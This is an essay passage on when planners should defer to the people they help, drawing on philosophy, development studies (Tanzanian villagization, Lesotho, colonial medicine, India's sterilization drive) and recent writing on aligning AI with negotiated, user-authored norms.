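A person can be wrong about their own good and still be the one entitled to decide. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared this authority to national sovereignty. A foreign government does not gain the right to run a country just because it could do so better than the country's own government.

Ben-Moshe describes a case that separates this argument from the others. Mr. R., a forty-two-year-old father of three, breaks his neck when a horse throws him. He is paralysed and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to make decisions, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, because she and the children mattered most to him. An intern thinks that the trauma has distorted his judgment and that the doctors should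 refuse.

The intern can appeal to what Ben-Moshe calls Mr. R.'s true self, meaning the stable values closest to the centre of his outlook. The evidence for these values lies mostly in the past, here in what he told his wife. She can also appeal to his ideal self, whose judgments would be more coherent. Mr. R. might say, for instance, that he wants to die at once but also that he most wants to see his son marry next year. Both appeals rely on the patient's own values, so Ben-Moshe thinks interference on either basis is easier to justify than giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness on the grounds that society thinks the patient's religion is false.

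Someone who believes Mr. R. has the authority to decide can agree with everything the intern says about his values and still think that his doctors must do as he asks. If they knew for certain that in a year he would be glad to be alive, they would have an excellent reason to tell him so and ask him to wait, but the decision would still be his.

Dax Cowart held this view about his own life. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas burned most of his body and blinded him. He repeatedly asked to die, but his doctors treated him anyway. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but he always maintained that the doctors had been wrong to overrule him. Only the last of the four readings of a refusal fits what he said.

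The philosopher Joseph Raz held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. This limits his general account of authority, in which a person normally has legitimate authority over someone who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by taking that person's directions than by relying on their own judgment. An all-knowing agency would pass this test on almost every subject. The dispute is then about which matters people should decide for themselves. Whether to stay on a ventilator is a strong candidate, whereas few people would insist on choosing their own dose of an antibiotic.

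Ben-Moshe also asks whether the person could come to see the error by deliberating, or only through some non-rational conversion. The answer affects how a planner should use its knowledge. If argument could persuade Mr. R., his doctors can try that before they consider overruling him. If only a conversion would change his mind, he will find it harder to see the truth of their claim that they are acting on his own values.

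Even strong believers in personal authority accept limits to it. It covers a person's own life, but the mother in the river town is also choosing what her children drink. Her right to risk diarrhoea herself is much stronger than her right to risk it for a two-year-old, so the agency has a case for acting that isn't paternalistic towards her. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sold themselves into slavery, because that person would be using their freedom to give it up permanently. Gerald Dworkin concluded from this that even an argument from the value of free choice allows some paternalism, if it preserves a wider range of choices for the person later.

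The authority also belongs only to people who count as competent, and someone has to judge who they are. Mill excluded children and whole peoples he called barbarians. He considered despotism legitimate for those peoples if it aimed at their improvement. He had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

### Rulers who speak for the "real" self

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture in 1958, traces how a ruler can present coercion as freedom. It distinguishes *negative liberty*, the area within which others do not interfere with a person, from *positive liberty*, which is being one's own master.

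The wish for self-mastery is innocent, but it suggests that people can be slaves to their passions. They then seem to have two selves, a rational one that should rule and an impulsive one that needs discipline. Some thinkers go further and identify the rational self with something larger than the person, such as a state, a class or a church. When that body forces its members to obey, it can claim that it is carrying out their true will and so setting them free.

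Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He also thought that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine more urgently than personal liberty. But he objected to treating what someone would choose, if they were different, as what they have in fact chosen, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". A ruler who does this can dismiss the person's protests as coming from the wrong self.

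Railton avoids this step. Under his definition, clear fluids are good for Lonnie, but that doesn't imply that Lonnie has asked for them. Yudkowsky also distinguishes Fred's decision from his volition, although calling box B Fred's "volition" makes it easier for others to treat it as his consent. By Berlin's standard, an agency that fences the river may say that it is restricting the town's freedom for the sake of its health, but not that the town has really chosen the fence.

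That part of Berlin's argument doesn't depend on what the planner knows. Even an all-knowing agency would be coercing the people it held back from the river. His warning about rulers would still apply too, because knowledge does not make a ruler benevolent. A planner who knew exactly how each person responds to every phrase would also be extremely good at manipulating them. Berlin, following Kant, thought that deceiving people to steer them towards goals only the reformer can see treats them as objects, even when it benefits them. The people of the town would also need some way to tell an all-knowing agency from one that only claimed to be all-knowing.

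Most of these objections would not apply to a planner with perfect knowledge and proven goodwill. Quentin Skinner's lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, suggests why some people would still object. Skinner revives an older idea of freedom, in which people are unfree if they depend on someone else's will, even if that person never interferes. On this view, a town that can drink from the river only because a kindly agency permits it has already lost some freedom.

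Berlin claimed that positive liberty had in practice lent itself to tyranny more easily than negative liberty, though he admitted that rulers could abuse either. His history is open to question. Skinner traces Berlin's language about the "real" self to the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who drew heavily on T. H. Green. Green used positive liberty to defend factory laws and limits on the sale of alcohol in Victorian Britain. An elected parliament passed those laws and could repeal them. The danger may therefore come more from rulers whom nobody can remove than from the idea of a better self.

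### Wanting little because little is available

Deference seems hardest to defend when people have learned to want only what they can get. Berlin himself illustrated the problem with a man who has a wounded leg. The man can heal the leg, or he can cut it off and train himself to want nothing that requires it. If freedom were just the ability to do what one wants, a tyrant could make people free by conditioning them to want less.

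The political theorist Jon Elster gave the problem its standard analysis in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. He thought it happens without the person's awareness, unlike the deliberate self-discipline of a Stoic. He also distinguished it from learning, and a change of circumstances can help tell the two apart. Suppose a villager who prefers village life moves to a city and comes to prefer that. If she returns and prefers the village again, her preferences seem to follow whatever is available. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something from living in both.

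The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to deprived women. He cited a survey of widows and widowers in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, though Sen regarded widows as especially deprived. The survey asked about people's health, not what they wanted, so it doesn't show that the widows would have turned down a doctor. They may have had a lower standard for good health or been unwilling to complain. Either way, a government that helped only those who reported a problem would have missed nearly all the widows.

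The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a case closer to the river town in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme began discussing their situation with them, they had apparently felt no anger about it and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

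These cases weaken the argument from knowledge most, because they give a reason to doubt people's reports about their own condition. They weaken the endorsement constraint less, because it makes endorsement necessary for a benefit but not sufficient. The argument from authority remains largely intact, since a woman who has grown used to hardship can still be competent to decide. Letting a government cancel people's choices by declaring them adapted would also be dangerous, for the reason Berlin gave. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain opportunities for everyone, whether or not people ask for them, and generally leave adults free not to use them, as when a person with plenty of food chooses to fast.

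Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that a planner who suspects a woman has an adaptive preference has reason to look into it with her, but not to override her. Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change if she examined it and had better options. A planner can't confirm the last condition from a distance.

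Consider a woman who eats last and least in her household. She may think women need less food, in which case information could help. She may think she deserves less, which calls for a longer conversation. Or she may want more food but have judged that she would lose the protection of her husband's family if she demanded it. Her preference would then be a sensible response to bad options, and a planner who changed the preference without changing the options could leave her worse off. Khader therefore resists the idea that adaptation shows a general inability to choose. People who have accepted one deprivation often choose shrewdly about everything else.

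The planner in Khader's account still starts with a view about what flourishing requires, and someone who distrusts all such views will distrust this one. But the woman can challenge it, and the planner may be the one who has misunderstood. An all-knowing planner would already understand her reasons, so it wouldn't need to ask about them. It would still need her help to change the preference by reflection, because she has to do the reflecting.

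### When people's own answers conflict

Deferring to people also requires knowing what they have said or chosen, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question. Barbara McNeil and colleagues showed this in 1982 by asking people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. They told some respondents that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while with radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others received the same figures as numbers of deaths. Of those who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths, and the wording affected doctors as much as patients.

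People can also contradict themselves when asked in two ways that should give the same result. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990), most people chose an 8/9 chance of winning $4 over a 1/9 chance of winning $40. But when asked what each bet was worth to them, most people put a higher price on the long shot. A planner would therefore give them the safer bet if deferring to their choices, but the long shot if deferring to their prices.

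Mr. R.'s two statements raise the same problem over time, as do the households that accepted a filter and then went back to the river. How to choose between such answers depends on the reason for deferring. If the aim is to use what people know, a planner should give more weight to answers that come from experience and stay the same under different wordings, so a household's view after a year with the filter counts for more than its thanks on the first day. If the aim is to respect people's authority to decide, the planner should usually follow the latest decision a competent person has made on fair terms. Similarly, an election result can bind people even though the order of names on the ballot changed some votes.

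A planner can word a question in more than one way and see whose answers change. Deference gives clear guidance for people whose answers stay the same. But a patient who chooses surgery after reading survival rates and radiation after reading death rates has given the doctor conflicting instructions, and the wording the doctor uses at the final appointment may determine the treatment.

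## The case for deciding together with recipients

If a patient prefers surgery when his options are described one way and radiation when they are described another way, his doctor could talk it over with him. In an hour the patient might ask what the first month after an operation is like, remember an uncle who had radiation, and realize that he mainly wants to be back at work by spring. The doctor could not have found the resulting preference in his file, because he didn't have it when he arrived.

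Defenders of joint decisions think that people form many of their preferences through conversation. If they are right, a planner who records what people want now is asking too early, and one who models what they would want with better information leaves out the conversation in which they would make up their minds. Planner and recipients should therefore work out both the goal and the means together.

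### Needs that people discover by talking

Amartya Sen develops this idea in *Development as Freedom* (1999). He values political freedom for its own sake, and because voters can punish a government that ignores them. He also thinks people work out what they need partly by discussing it. In an essay from the same year, he points out that nobody counts immortality as a need, because nobody can supply it. People begin to call a hardship a need once they believe someone could prevent it, and they often learn this from one another, as the malnourished women Nussbaum met seem to have done.

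Sen compares fertility in China and the Indian state of Kerala. China introduced its one-child policy in 1979, and by 1991 its fertility rate had fallen from 2.8 to 2.0 children per woman. Over the same years, Kerala's rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 without compulsion. Sen attributes Kerala's decline to women's education and open discussion of the advantages of smaller families. Kerala is good evidence that many families can change their minds about family size without being forced, but the comparison can't separate the effect of discussion from that of education.

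Yudkowsky tried to allow for discussion by having his proposed AI simulate how people would influence one another. Even if the simulation predicted their conclusion correctly, the people themselves would not have heard the arguments, and would have no more reason than before to accept it.

### Who holds the pen

Robert Chambers, in *Whose Reality Counts?* (1997), argues that many development projects failed because powerful outsiders imposed their own picture of poor people's lives. His earlier article *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)* (1994) gives an example from the Philippines. Research staff wrote a questionnaire about the problems they thought important, and concluded from the answers that the farmers' most pressing problem was declining soil fertility. They spent two years on research that farmers didn't use. The staff later learned from open-ended conversations that the main problem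 was a weed called cogon, which forced farmers to leave land fallow for long periods.

In participatory rural appraisal, the approach Chambers promoted, outsiders start an exercise, hand villagers the stick, pen or chalk, and try not to interrupt. The villagers might draw their village on the ground and put a card on each house showing who lives there. To compare kinds of tree, they decide what matters and score each kind with seeds. To describe the rains, they lay out twelve stones for the months, then add a seed for each wet day and broken sticks for the amount of rain. Everyone can see the result, so even a neighbour who can't read can point out a mistake and correct it.

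These exercises can lead to a plan. Chambers describes villagers who mapped a degraded forest, counted the surviving rootstock in sample plots and calculated how many trees to plant. They then debated which species they wanted and how many of each to raise in the nursery.

Villagers' information can also be more accurate than a survey. Researchers at a medical college in Vellore, in southern India, classified 412 households by wealth, using data on housing, income, assets and the number of dresses per person. Groups of local women and men classified the same households from their own knowledge, which included who was in debt and whose job was temporary. The two classifications agreed for 62% of households. Senior researchers investigated about half of the disagreements and found the villagers were right in 92% of those cases.

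Chambers notes that such rankings work best when the facts are common knowledge and nobody expects to gain from a false answer. The second condition may fail if the households ranked poorest will receive something free.

An agency could get accurate information from the villagers and still decide without them, for example by photographing their map, taking it back to the capital and planning there. Chambers (1994), in *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal*, calls this kind of work extractive and warns that people were already labelling it participatory.

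### Consultation and control

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Its examples come mostly from American anti-poverty programmes, especially Model Cities, a federal scheme to improve poor urban neighbourhoods. The ladder has eight rungs, shown here with what each might mean in the river town.

| Rung | Arnstein's category | In the river town |
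|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | The town receives the money and runs the water programme |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats on the board that decides |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and agency negotiate the plan, under rules neither can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A few hand-picked residents advise, and the agency decides |
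| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The agency surveys households, then does what it thinks best |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Posters announce that filters are coming |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Mothers attend classes to correct their attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | A residents' committee signs a plan that nobody has explained to it |

Officials who only consult recipients can ignore the answers or be misled by them. Survey after survey found that poor housewives most wanted small playgrounds for young children. But most of the women did not know what else was on offer, and assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Their modest wishes look like adaptive preferences, but a list of the options might have been enough to change them.

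Consultation can still improve a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead, although the residents could not have forced the planners to listen.

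Residents of Philadelphia gained that power by threatening to protest against the city's application for federal money. Officials gave them a couple of weeks to review the application of more than 400 pages. The residents rewrote the section on participation, and the city adopted their version word for word. Their organization got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and over $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organizers. No plan could go to the city council until the organization had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences, although the council kept the final veto. According to Arnstein, residents had significant power in only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities, and in all but one of these they got it by making angry demands.

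Exercising this kind of power takes a lot of time. Some residents went to three to five meetings a week. One woman said that when surveyors came, "my washing doesn't get done that day". The mother in the river town, who would rather spend twenty minutes with her children than filter water, might not want to spend her evenings on a water committee either. If only people with free evenings attend, the committee will know least about the households that find filtering hardest.

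### Participation as cover

By the end of the twentieth century, participation had become standard practice in aid. In *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari (2001) brought together critics who thought it often served the powerful. Christens and Speer (2006), reviewing the debate in *Tyranny/Transformation*, write that one of the book's main charges is that participation often just lends credibility to decisions agencies have already made. Participatory Methods' *From an article to a world view* (2026) credits Cooke and Kothari with calling this "facipulation", or manipulation through facilitation.

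This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the agency's donors will pay only for filters, and the agency calls a meeting to ask the town what it needs. Many residents would prefer a well, but they have seen the boxes of filters on the truck and guess that if they ask for a well they will get nothing. So they ask for filters, and the agency reports that the community chose them. If the filters are sitting unused a year later, the agency's record of the request makes the residents look fickle.

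The critics also argue that participation can strengthen local elites. A tenant who contradicts her landlord at a public meeting takes a risk, and the facilitator who encouraged her to speak will soon leave. An agency may therefore record the opinions of those who could safely speak as local knowledge. Arnstein's ladder does not measure this problem, because it ranks citizens' power relative to officials, not to one another. A water programme run by three landowning families in the town's name could still be on the top rung. Arnstein accepted that the poor are not a single bloc, and her list of arguments against community control included the claim that it can empower new opportunists who treat the poor no better than the old ones did.

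As a partial remedy, practitioners can meet separately with poorer households, or with women, and bring the groups together only after each has set out its own priorities. This protects people while they form an opinion, but someone still has to defend that opinion at the joint meeting, where their landlord may be present.

The best-known reply is *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?* (2004), edited by Samuel Hickey and Giles Mohan. According to Christens and Speer, the book recommends more modest claims for most projects rather than trying to refute the critics, and holds that participation can change who has power only as part of a wider struggle for citizenship, under a state that responds to its people. On this view, a development worker may sometimes help the poor more by making officials accountable than by running village exercises. That would help the tenant, because she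 could complain to a court or vote against a councillor long after the facilitator had gone. This approach offers much less to people whose government is unaccountable, and aid agencies often work in such places.

McKinnon (2014), in *Robert Chambers' ox*, draws on more than a hundred participatory exercises, nearly all with small farmers in Asia and the South Pacific. He remains convinced that the method works, but he found that later events undermine it so often that they should count as part of the phenomenon. If so, agencies should judge participation by what usually happens afterwards.

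Trials can measure whether participation improves results. To judge whether a meeting counts as endorsement, a planner can ask a simpler question, which is whether the residents could have refused the filters. If the filters would have arrived regardless, the town's approval is very weak evidence that people wanted them.

### Negotiated rules for AI

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. It rejects the goal of adding up everyone's preferences and satisfying the total. Suppose most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers favours building it, even though the copyright holders have a reasonable objection. The paper proposes instead that everyone with a stake negotiate norms for each kind of system, and these norms might give copyright holders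 a veto.

They doubt that a single AI could optimize the preferences of all humanity, partly for Hayek's reasons. They also think that no company able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, so its makers' values would probably dominate. Negotiated norms require less agreement, since people who could never agree on how to rank every possible outcome can still agree that cars should obey the rules of the road.

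*Positive Alignment*, by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, goes further by asking AI to promote human flourishing, but wants this flourishing to be "user-authored". The paper contrasts consented guidance with technocratic imposition, and the difference lies in who sets the goal. A woman who wants to sleep more might tell her assistant to stop chatting after eleven at night, which authorizes it to hold her to her own goal. A company would be imposing a goal if it decided that its users should sleep more and made the assistant duller at night without telling them. The distinction is less helpful if the woman tells the assistant at half past eleven to carry on, because she gave both instructions and someone has to decide which one counts.

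Companies have also asked the public for rules. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited a demographically representative group of a thousand people to draft principles for an AI. The researchers trained a model on the principles, and it showed less social bias than before and performed equally well on benchmarks. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed some of its rules for model behaviour where respondents disagreed with them. It rejected some proposals as too risky, including ones on erotica and custom political content.

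OpenAI may have been right to refuse, since a risky model can harm people who never took part. But because the company kept the final decision, the exercise ranks no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder. The Anthropic participants had more influence over the wording, but this did not give them control over which model the company offers to the public.

Negotiation may also fail to produce agreement. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, argue that much work on AI alignment rests on the unstated assumption that rational people would eventually converge on one set of values under ideal conditions. They compare this assumption to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They drop the assumption and treat lasting disagreement as the normal state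 of a society.

Leibo and colleagues still think information and discussion can settle some disputes. For clashes between worldviews, they look to courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which let people live together without agreeing. They would let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms, keep revising those norms, and divide oversight among many bodies. For example, a town that disagrees about filtering its water could keep one filtered tap and one unfiltered tap.

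Peaceful coexistence is a low standard, however. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that it can rest on coercion, or on powerful people's interest in keeping a system that others resent. A community can be stable because its weaker members have given up objecting, and an AI that adapted to its norms would help keep them quiet. Khader's method is to ask a woman about her reasons and what she would choose if she had better options. This would be more likely to reveal that she had given up objecting than checking for open conflict would.

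### People who cannot be asked, or not in time

Some recipients can't take part in any discussion. The two-year-olds in the river town drink the water too, and people not yet born will live with whatever the town builds. Other recipients could take part, but not soon enough in an emergency. If cholera reached the town, a committee that met once a month would be too slow to help.

The town can decide in advance how to handle an emergency. Residents might agree to let a nurse close the landing for seven days after a confirmed case, as long as she then explains the closure at a public meeting. They would have consented to the rule, though not to each closure, and could take the power away from a nurse who misused it.

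Where no such rule exists, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an AI could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. The paper argues that something like this is unavoidable, because no real agreement covers every case, and that it would greatly reduce the effort of negotiating. It also points out that agreement is often unnecessary, because when a system barely affects outsiders, each group can use its own system.

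Relying on hypothetical agreement means relying again on the planner's model of what recipients want, which defenders of joint decisions hoped to avoid. An AI that predicts how the town would have voted does on a small scale what Yudkowsky's AI would do for humanity, and Berlin would object to calling the prediction a vote. The risk is smaller when the AI fills a gap in a rule that people actually made, because they can see what it did and correct it at the next meeting. People not yet born cannot make such corrections. A planner can appoint someone to argue for them, as courts do for young children, but the advocate has no instructions from them and must act as a trustee.

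## What happened when states imposed improvement

In December 1973, President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania ordered the country's rural population to live in villages. He wanted farmers to have schools, clinics and clean water. *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa* (Spalding, 1996) describes him as widely respected for his integrity and devotion to his people. Over the next three years, officials moved at least five million people and burned many of the houses they left behind. Farming suffered so badly that the country had to import huge amounts of food.

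Perhaps the planners knew too little about farming to arrange farmers' lives for them. Or perhaps they could have learned but had no need to, because nobody could stop them. Better information would let a future planner solve the first problem but not the second.

### Why simple plans fail

Scott argues in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that the worst state schemes of the twentieth century had four things in common. Officials had simplified society so that they could administer it, replacing varied local arrangements with standard ones such as permanent surnames, uniform measures and maps of who owned what. The leaders behind the schemes held high-modernist beliefs. The state was authoritarian and willing to use its full force. Finally, war, revolution or colonial rule had left society too weak to resist.

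Scott regards simplification as ordinary and often useful, since a government that doesn't know where people live will struggle to vaccinate them. He accepts that high modernism can produce good reforms where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens. In his view, high modernism becomes deadly when a state can force its plans on people who can't resist.

These conditions explain how a government can carry out a bad plan, but not why the plan is bad. Scott argues that such plans are bad because they leave out local knowledge. Every working farm, factory or city relies on habits and improvisations that nobody has written down. In a work-to-rule strike, workers follow the official rules exactly, and production nearly stops. A plan that contains only the official rules is therefore incomplete, and a government that forbids everything else will make the plan fail.

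British officials in the lower Shire Valley of colonial Malawi told farmers to plant on ridges to prevent soil erosion. The farmers resisted, and later research supported them. On that sandy soil, ridges led to larger gullies in the rainy season, then dried out and made white ants more likely to attack the crops' roots. The officials had applied one solution to the whole valley, while farmers varied their methods with the floods, the soil and the size of their families.

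DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, points out that this is largely Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, which Scott barely acknowledges. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* instead criticizes Scott for treating force as only one cause among several. It compares his list to an explanation of wildfires that mentions overgrown brush, a dry season, strong winds and a committed arsonist. On this view, Scott should have written mainly about authoritarianism, because simplification and confidence in science do limited damage without it.

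### Tanzania's planned villages

When Nyerere became president in 1962, about eleven million of Tanzania's twelve million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. He told parliament that the government could not give them schools, hospitals, electricity or clean water unless they moved closer together. By 1967 he had added a socialist aim. He feared that a class of rich farmers would reduce their neighbours to hired labourers, and he wanted people to farm together in *ujamaa* villages, named after a Swahili word for familyhood.

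Julius Nyerere at first insisted that Tanzanians should join ujamaa villages by choice. A few families would move their houses closer together and plant a shared field, and their success would attract others. But in the same statement he said officials might sometimes have to make farmers grow a particular crop until they realized that it gave them a more secure living. He expected the farmers to endorse the policy later, and when few people volunteered to join villages, he applied the same reasoning to village settlement.

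Some people had set up communal villages before Nyerere asked them to. From 1960, young party activists in the remote Songea district founded what became fifteen villages, with their own school, grain mill and marketing association. Nyerere held one of them up as a model. Then officials ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco. The villagers protested because they thought it was hard work for no profit. In 1968 Nyerere's ruling party closed the villages down for being too independent, banning their association and seizing its assets. The villages were the closest thing Tanzania had to the scheme Nyerere had described, though outside donors had supported them generously, so it is hard to know whether they could have covered their own costs.

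In 1970 President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania gave officials fourteen months to move everyone in the drought-prone Dodoma region into villages. People there remembered a famine from the year before, and officials told them that only those who lived in the villages would receive food aid in the next one. Nyerere extended the order to the whole country in 1973. Juma Mwapachu, who ran the operation in one district, explained that the state had to act as a "father" and make sure its people chose a better life.

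Planners had allowed a day to design each village in Dodoma, and in the national campaign they had even less time. They thought a sudden move would help break farmers' old habits. Soldiers and militia brought trucks, and if people refused to take down their houses, officials did. Many sites were along main roads, where officials could reach them easily, and Nyerere saw villages made up of a single street several miles long.

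He reported that two million people were living in villages in 1973, nine million in June 1975, and thirteen million, in 7,684 villages, by 1977. He concluded that about 70% of Tanzanians had moved house. That figure is probably too high, because in some regions officials relabelled existing settlements as planned villages. Officials knew their careers depended on such numbers, and they counted a few truckloads of angry people at a site marked with surveyors' stakes as a village.

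Roughly 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. People had to walk long distances to their fields, so they could no longer guard their crops against animals and pests. Crowding helped cholera and livestock diseases spread. Between 1973 and 1975, the government spent 1.2 billion shillings on imported food, which Nyerere said would have bought a cow for every family. Drought also reduced harvests in those years, so not all of this spending was due to resettlement.

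The record on services is better, though some villages had no water when people arrived and the government could not afford all the schools it had promised. Official figures show primary school enrolment rising from about a third of children in 1970 to more than nine in ten a decade later. Larger settlements made it easier to reach children, but the government was also running a national drive for universal primary education, and it did not need to burn houses to build schools.

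Villagers rarely fought when trucks came to move them. Some asked for a written contract and wanted the promised services in place before they would move, while others left the new villages as soon as they could. Villagers did as little as possible on the communal fields and saved their effort for their private plots. Village leaders overstated the size of the communal fields and were reluctant to fine neighbours for neglecting them. Many villages eventually divided the communal field into household plots. Scott thinks this evasion and the state's unwillingness to use Stalin's methods made villagization much less destructive than it could have been.

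Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, disputes the motives in this account. Scott describes villagization as an attempt to make people easier to control, and treats it as typical of modern states that pursue development. Lal replies that Scott leaves out what Tanzanians believed, treats an African programme as a copy of a Western one, and treats a divided government as a single actor. The government admired the traditional African family and Maoist China as well as tractors. It told villages to rely on themselves but also promised them the services of a welfare state. In 1970 a party newspaper warned officials not to attract settlers with promises of material benefits, and urged them to talk about the dignity of communal life instead.

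Lal's evidence makes it harder to see villagization as simply a plan for control, but it doesn't change the account of what happened to the farms. Schneider, in *Government of Development*, also finds that the narrow interests of Tanzania's elite cannot explain the use of force. If so, replacing selfish officials with sincere ones would not have been enough to prevent it. Mwapachu's remark about fathers suggests that some officials used force because they were sure they were helping.

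### Cattle as savings in Lesotho

*The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, examines a rural development project that relied much less on force. The World Bank and the Canadian government paid for the project, which ran from 1975 to 1984 around Thaba-Tseka, in the mountains of Lesotho. Its planners described the residents as subsistence farmers, cut off from markets, who kept too many poor-quality cattle out of tradition. They offered better breeds, fenced pasture and a place to sell animals, and expected the residents to become commercial ranchers.

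Most households lived mainly on wages that men earned in South African mines, and the men bought cattle to save those wages for retirement. A man who kept cash at home would face constant requests for it. Money he had put into cattle was safer, because custom discouraged selling an animal except in serious need. A convenient cattle market was of little use to him because he wanted his savings to be hard to spend.

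The project also fenced off common grazing land for an association of selected farmers who agreed to manage it commercially. Other residents cut the fence, stole the gates and let their animals in, and someone burned down the manager's office.

This refusal seems to fit the second reading, in which the planner has missed something that recipients value. But the recipients did not all value it equally. A wife could usually insist that her husband spend cash on the household, but he largely controlled his cattle, so the custom protected his savings partly from her. A planner who asked only the owners would have learned why they would not sell, but not whether their wives wanted them to.

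Ferguson also doubted that the planners were simply misinformed. Everyone in Lesotho knew about the mines. An aid agency could do nothing about South Africa's labour policy, but it could help isolated farmers who needed roads and better cattle. The agency therefore had a reason to describe Lesotho as a country of isolated farmers. If Ferguson is right, more research would not have helped much unless someone could have made the agency act on it.

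The project left the district with a road and more government offices, but it did not turn local herders into ranchers. Its staff could not force people to sell their cattle, so when the project failed, donors lost a great deal of money but most residents kept their savings.

### What coercion did to later trust

People who have experienced force may refuse other help for decades, even when it works. Two groups of economists have used vaccination records to measure this.

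*The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) studies campaigns against sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams visited villages in Cameroon and four neighbouring colonies and examined people, often at gunpoint. In Cameroon they examined 663,971 people in 1928 alone. An early drug, atoxyl, left up to 20% of patients partly or completely blind. Later the teams injected whole villages with Lomidine to prevent the disease, although doctors considered it too dangerous for Europeans. The drug could cause gangrene and death, and it turned out not to prevent the disease.

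Lowes and Montero used thirty years of military records to work out how often the teams had visited each area, and compared this with health surveys from 1994 to 2014. On average, children in the surveys had received about half of nine standard vaccine doses. Fifteen years of visits, roughly the average, were associated with a 5.8 percentage point decrease in that share. The surveys also offered adults a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV. Only 4.8% refused overall, but fifteen years of visits were associated with a 5.4 percentage point increase in the refusal rate.

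The French might have visited areas that already differed in ways that affect vaccination today. To address this, Lowes and Montero used only the differences in visits predicted by how well the soil suits cassava. People who grow cassava soak it in rivers and ponds, where tsetse flies live, and they clear less land than millet farmers do, which leaves more bush for the flies. The teams therefore visited places better suited to cassava more often. With this method, the estimated effects of fifteen years of visits were larger, at 12.5 points for vaccination and 8.2 for refusals. The vaccination estimate is imprecise, however, and falls to about 4 points without adjusting for people's education and wealth.

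Cameroon also offered a way to check this, because Britain had governed part of it and had run no such campaigns there. Within fifty kilometres of the old border, soil suited to cassava predicted lower vaccination and more refusals on the French side, but it predicted neither on the British side. The mistrust also seems to have been limited to medicine. People in heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, police and local governments as much as people elsewhere did, and World Bank projects in those areas did worse only if they concerned health.

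The French campaigns combined force with harmful drugs, and the British side of the border had neither, so comparing the two can't show whether people would have forgiven the soldiers if the injections had worked. India is a partial test, because its government forced people to undergo an operation that worked as doctors said it would.

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and began to rule by decree. The central government had long given each state a yearly sterilization target, but now it put heavy pressure on officials to meet these targets. Teachers and health workers could lose their pay if they recruited too few people. More than eight million people, mostly men, were sterilized in 1976–77. A later commission of inquiry received 1,690 reports of deaths.

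Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, measured coercion in each state by how far it exceeded its target:

coercion = (sterilizations carried out − target) / target

A state that exactly met its target scores 0, and one that carried out twice its target number of sterilizations scores 1. The large states averaged 1.08. Kerala narrowly missed its target and scored −0.04, and its birth rates fell without compulsion over the following decade.

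They then used a 1982 survey to compare children born before and after the drive began, both within the same village and within the same family. In a state that scored 1, a child born afterwards was about 14 percentage points less likely to have received any vaccine than the change in states that scored 0 would predict, and the average rate was 75%. For the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the difference was about 7 points and the average rate was 20%, though this result is less certain when comparing siblings. The journal version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), measures coercion by the rise in sterilizations in each district and also finds a substantial drop in vaccination.

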